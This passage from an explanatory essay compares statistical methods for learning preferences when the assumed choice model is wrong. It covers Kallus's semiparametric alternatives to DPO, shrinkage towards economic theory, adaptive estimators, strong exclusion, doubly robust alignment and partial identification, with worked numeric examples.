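t(A, B) = log(growth of A) − log(growth of B) = [r(A) − r(B)]/λ

Economists call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers affect the rater's choice only through one number, the index t. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, then t = log 4, or 1.39. With λ = 1, DPO must predict that 80% of raters prefer A. If only 65% do, DPO has to change the language model, whereas Kallus's methods can change the curve.

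Kallus proposes three estimators. One of them, PSPO, takes a candidate policy, sorts the comparisons by index and finds the rising curve that best fits the choices. Where the observed shares fall, it averages neighbours, so shares of 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% in equally large groups become 40%, 55%, 55% and 80%. It then looks for the policy whose best curve makes the choices most probable. He proved that PSPO converges to the best policy, but not how fast, and it can be hard to optimise because small changes in the policy can make the fit jump.

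OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar indices. Its main advantage is that errors in the curve have little effect on the policy, because the effect is roughly proportional to the square of the error. OSPO cannot distinguish a policy from its opposite, so it needs a final check that a higher index goes with more choices of the answer the index favours.

To avoid estimating the curve, RSPO takes one comparison in which the rater chose the first answer and one in which the rater chose the second, and tries to give the first answer a larger advantage where the rater chose it. This can require far more data than OSPO. In one setting that Kallus works out, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving that error would take 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times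 as much with RSPO.

Even with a free curve, the data determine the differences in reward up to a common positive factor, provided there are at least three possible answers and the comparisons cover a continuous range of differences. A change in the curve could offset any stretching of the differences, but the stretched differences must still add up. If A is 1 better than B and B is 1 better than C, A must be 2 better than C. Squaring these differences keeps their order but gives 1, 1 and 4, which no set of rewards can produce. The remaining factor has no effect on the final policy, because the drift limit determines how far training goes.

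The guarantees also require that the comparisons cover the answers the starting model gives and that the language model can express the best policy. If it can't, each estimator may produce a different approximation. The curve must also be the same for every prompt and pair, which isn't the case if, for example, raters pay less attention to long answers. Kallus notes that if the curve can vary freely, except that equally good answers each win half the time, the data reveal only which answer in each pair is better. That is generally too little to identify the best policy when the policy is flexible.

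Kallus tested the estimators on simulated raters. In the most extreme case, raters chose the better option 56% of the time when the difference was 1 and 94% of the time when it was 2. In each of 1,000 runs, a small neural network learned from 1,000 comparisons to choose among ten actions. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As it became less logistic, DPO's reward fell while OSPO remained the best method. PSPO's results were lower but fairly steady. RSPO also got worse, because the practical version replaces its exact objective with a logistic approximation.

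In a second experiment, a small Qwen3 language model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and simulated raters chose between them according to an existing reward model. DPO again did worse as the curve became less logistic, and the new methods were more robust. This time RSPO was the most stable, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results. The experiment had only four repetitions. It supports the claim that these methods can cope with a wrong curve, but because the raters were simulated, it doesn't test whether people's choices follow any single curve.

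### Shrinking towards a theory

Another approach uses the whole theory but reduces its influence if the data contradict it. Fessler and Kasy (2019), in *How to Use Economic Theory to Improve Estimators*, do this in three steps:

1. Estimate the quantities of interest without the theory.
2. Fit the theory to those estimates, and use the misfit that sampling noise can't explain to estimate τ², the typical squared distance between the theory and the truth.
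3. Take a weighted average of the theory's values and the original estimates.

The weight on the theory is

w = v / (v + τ²)

where v is the sampling variance of the original estimate. Suppose τ² is 0.01 and each observation has a noise variance of 1, so v is 1/n with n observations per quantity. If there are enough quantities to estimate τ² well and the theory has few parameters of its own, the weights and expected squared errors are roughly:

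| Observations per quantity | Weight on the theory | Error of the theory alone | Error without the theory | Error of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the theory is exactly right, τ² is 0 and the weight stays near 100% however much data the analyst collects.

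Fessler and Kasy applied the method to the demand for petrol, using data on 3,640 American households. Economic theory implies that people don't buy more of a good when its price rises, if they are compensated for the lost purchasing power. Estimates made without the theory violated this at high and low prices. The weighted estimates of this price effect were close to zero or negative at all prices, because the theory fitted the data well enough to get most of the weight. In another application, a standard theory with two types of worker fitted American wage data less well, so the weighted estimates stayed closer to those of a flexible model with eight types.

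The method usually beats ignoring the theory, but not always. Fessler and Kasy proved that it has a lower expected squared error if the estimates have normally distributed errors with equal variance and the theory imposes more restrictions than half the number of quantities plus two. They also constructed a counterexample with unequal variances, in which the theory predicts that every quantity is 0. Half of the quantities are 0, and the analyst measures these exactly. The others are 2, and their estimates have a sampling variance of 2. Because the exact measurements fit the theory perfectly, the method gives the theory full weight everywhere. Its average squared error is then 2, compared with 1 for the original estimates.

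A reward learner could use the Bradley-Terry model as the theory in Fessler and Kasy's method. With 20 answers, it could estimate the log-odds for each of the 190 pairs separately, then shrink these estimates towards values that 20 rewards, one per answer, can produce. But this requires repeated comparisons of every pair, and in language-model training each answer typically appears in only one comparison. The method improves estimates that the data could provide without the theory, so it offers no protection where only the theory can supply an estimate.

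### Combining two estimates of one quantity

Fessler and Kasy can judge a theory by how well it fits many quantities. An analyst who cares about a single number, such as how much people dislike waiting, may have only two estimates of it, a precise one that relies on a doubtful assumption and a noisier one that doesn't. The textbook procedure is to use the precise estimate unless the two differ significantly. But this test often misses a moderate bias, and the analyst then treats a biased estimate as unbiased.

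In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) propose a compromise between a precise estimate that may be biased and a more flexible one. They judge a method by how much its expected squared error can exceed that of an imaginary analyst who knows a limit on the bias. A simple rule comes close to the best possible result on this measure. If the two estimates are very close, the rule uses the precise one. Otherwise, it moves the flexible estimate towards the precise one by a fixed number of standard errors of the gap between them.

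One of their examples is the effect of an extra local newspaper on voter turnout in American presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. The precise estimate, which can go wrong if the effect varies between counties and years, is 0.26 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09. The flexible estimate is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.14. The gap has a standard error of about 0.107, and the best fixed number here is 0.64, so the combined estimate is

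0.43 − 0.64 × 0.107 = 0.36

The two original estimates don't differ significantly, so the textbook procedure would use the more precise one. The procedure's expected squared error can be more than double the imaginary analyst's, while the simple rule's is at most 46% higher than the analyst's.

The compromise works less well when one estimate is far more precise than the other. In a study of how much an extra year of school raises earnings, the precise estimate was 7.1% and the flexible one was 10.2%, with a standard error about 80 times as large. The compromise was also 7.1%, so the flexible estimate had no effect on it. If the precise estimate were badly biased, the compromise's expected squared error could be over five times that of the flexible estimate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping this error. With a cap 50% above the flexible estimate's error, their methods give 8.0% or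 8.5%, but lose most of the potential gain in precision.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) instead asks analysts to state how much they worry about a wrong model, and derives the best estimator for that degree of worry. For analysts who can't quantify that worry, the paper finds that simple adaptive rules for a single quantity perform almost as well as far more flexible ones.

### Protecting the quantity that matters

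A model can be badly wrong about one thing without distorting the estimate of another. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, work out when this is possible, using the demand for beer as their main example. In that example, the analyst wants to know how prices affect sales. The model also includes controls, such as brand and month, which affect sales but are not what the analyst wants to study.

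Brewers can charge more for beers that people like, so comparing prices with sales would understate how much higher prices deter buyers. Economists therefore look for excluded variables, such as the cost of transporting beer from the brewery, which affect the price but have no direct effect on demand. They use these variables as instruments, estimating the effect of price only from the price differences that the variables explain.

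An instrument isn't enough if the model handles the controls wrongly. Suppose weak, medium and strong beers are equally common, buyers value medium beer 2 units above the others, and each dollar lowers utility by 1. The analyst's model only allows utility to rise or fall steadily with strength. Medium beers come from further away, which adds a dollar to their average price, and transport costs also randomly raise or lower every beer's price by a dollar. The analyst will estimate that a dollar lowers utility by only 0.64, because the model attributes part of the taste for medium beer to its higher price.

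The remedy is to subtract the average transport cost for beers of the same strength from each beer's transport cost. The remainder is unrelated to strength, so a mistake about strength cannot affect the estimate, which becomes 1. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call the general condition strong exclusion. It requires enough instruments that depend on excluded variables and have the same average at all values of the controls, and it usually limits how many other instruments the analyst can use. In 2024 they knew of no published estimate of demand for competing products that satisfied it.

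They tested the idea by simulating a market with 39 beers, based on an earlier model of American beer demand. The analyst's model assumed that consumers' tastes were the same for all products of a brand, but in the simulation they differed. As these differences grew, the usual estimate of how strongly sales respond to price became more biased than an estimate that ignored how brewers set prices. The estimate with strong exclusion remained almost unbiased.

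Strong exclusion didn't help when the model was also wrong enough about how prices affect sales, and in the most severe case its bias was slightly larger than that of the usual estimate. Subtracting the averages also removes some of the useful variation in prices, so the estimates from the same amount of data are noisier, and their typical error was larger when the controls were nearly right. Averaging over broader groups keeps more of the variation, but protects only against mistakes that differ between those groups.

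In preference data, random server delays could serve as an excluded variable. They change how long a user waits for an answer but not what the answer says, so a developer could use them to estimate how much users dislike waiting, even with a poor model of what makes writing good. Length is harder to use this way, because telling a language model to write less also changes its tone and how much it explains. In the case of the woman who overlooked dish A, the website could vary the dish's position at random. Position affects whether she notices A but probably not how much she likes it, unless she reads a spot at the top of the page as a recommendation.

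### Two chances to be right

Doubly robust methods combine two models and need only one of them to be correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference optimisation. Its method converges to the right answer if it correctly models either people's preferences or how the starting model chooses its answers (the reference policy). The paper reports better and more robust results than existing algorithms.

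A simpler problem shows the general idea. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy's answers would beat a fixed rival, but has data only from the old policy. The old policy gives long answers 20% of the time and the new one 80%. Long answers beat the rival 70% of the time and short ones 40%, so the correct figure is 64%. A doubly robust estimate has two parts:

estimate = average prediction for the new policy + average of [weight × (actual result − predicted result)] in the old data

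The weight is how many times as often the new policy gives that kind of answer as the old one, which is 4 for long answers and 0.25 for short ones. If the preference model wrongly predicts 50% for both kinds, the first part is 50%. The second part is 0.2 × 4 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 14 percentage points, so the total is 64%. If the preference model is right, the differences between actual and predicted results average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

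If both are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Had the developer also believed that the old policy gave long answers 40% of the time, the estimate would have been about 55%. Developers who generated the answers can calculate the old policy's probabilities, but those who use a public dataset may not know which models wrote the answers. The estimate is also noisy when the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave, because those answers get large weights. The method still estimates what raters would choose, including any biases they have.

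### Reporting what the data leave open

Some methods report a range of answers instead of a single one. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of the theory from around 1990. The analyst states a weak assumption and calculates every value consistent with both the assumption and the data.

If the analyst assumes only that the woman missed dish A on at most half of her visits, the reward of A relative to B can be anywhere from −0.32 to 1.66. If scrolling records showed that she missed A on 30% to 45% of visits, the range would narrow to 0.41 to 1.17, which is enough to conclude that she prefers A. That conclusion holds as long as she missed A on more than 16% of visits.

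A confidence interval can allow for bias in a similar way. Armstrong and colleagues show how to calculate one that is valid as long as the bias stays within a stated limit. Analysts cannot use the data to choose this limit, because any interval that is valid however large the bias is must be nearly as wide, on average, as one based on the flexible estimate alone, even when there is no bias. In the newspaper example, 95% intervals based on the textbook procedure can contain the truth as little as 67% of the time. Intervals centred on the simple rule's estimate, but as wide as the flexible estimate's, contain it between 93% and 98% of the time.

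Bayesian analysts can also learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, studied regressions that assumed constant noise when the noise varied between data points. Ordinary Bayesian methods favoured complicated curves even though a simple one was correct. Tempering largely fixed this when they chose η by how well the method predicted each new observation from the earlier ones.

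Tempering helps less in the dishes example. With η = 0.1, 1,000 orders count as 100, so the analyst gives a 6% probability that she prefers A, instead of about 1 in 4 million. But tempering slows the growth of false confidence without changing where the estimate settles, so with 10,000 orders the tempered probability also falls to about 1 in 4 million. Choosing η by predictive accuracy wouldn't help, because the wrong model already predicts her orders perfectly.

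### When the error is somewhere else

Wider models may no longer identify the reward, but a narrow model may identify it only by assuming the answer to a question that the data can't settle, such as whether the woman always saw both dishes. A wide range of possible rewards is more useful if the assistant can respond to it, for example by showing her both dishes side by side. An assistant that must choose a dish immediately gets little help from a range that allows for either preference, so it makes sense to widen a model mainly where further data or outside knowledge could narrow the range again.

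A more flexible model can also hide an error. Once the site added dish C, the Bradley-Terry model no longer fitted the woman's choices, and the poor fit could have alerted the analyst. If the link function is free, rewards of 3 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C fit perfectly, using a curve that gives a 52% chance of choosing A over C (a difference of 1), 58% for B over A (a difference of 2) and 73% for B over C (a difference of 3). The analyst then no longer sees a poor fit, even though the model still ranks B above A.

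Applied to unlimited orders of A and B, the methods would lead to these conclusions:

| Method | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| Free link function | B |
| Shrinking towards the Bradley-Terry model | B, by 0.32 |
| Doubly robust estimate of her choices | B, which she orders 58% of the time |
| Tempered posterior with a fixed η | B, with near certainty |
| Bounds that let her miss A on up to half of visits | Either, from 0.32 in favour of B to 1.66 in favour of A |
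| Placing A at random where she always sees it | A, by 0.85, if position has no other effect |

The methods that confidently choose B all assume that she saw both dishes each time she ordered. The bounds and the random placement avoid this mistake, but an analyst would use them only after suspecting that she overlooks dishes, and her orders of A and B give no reason to suspect this.
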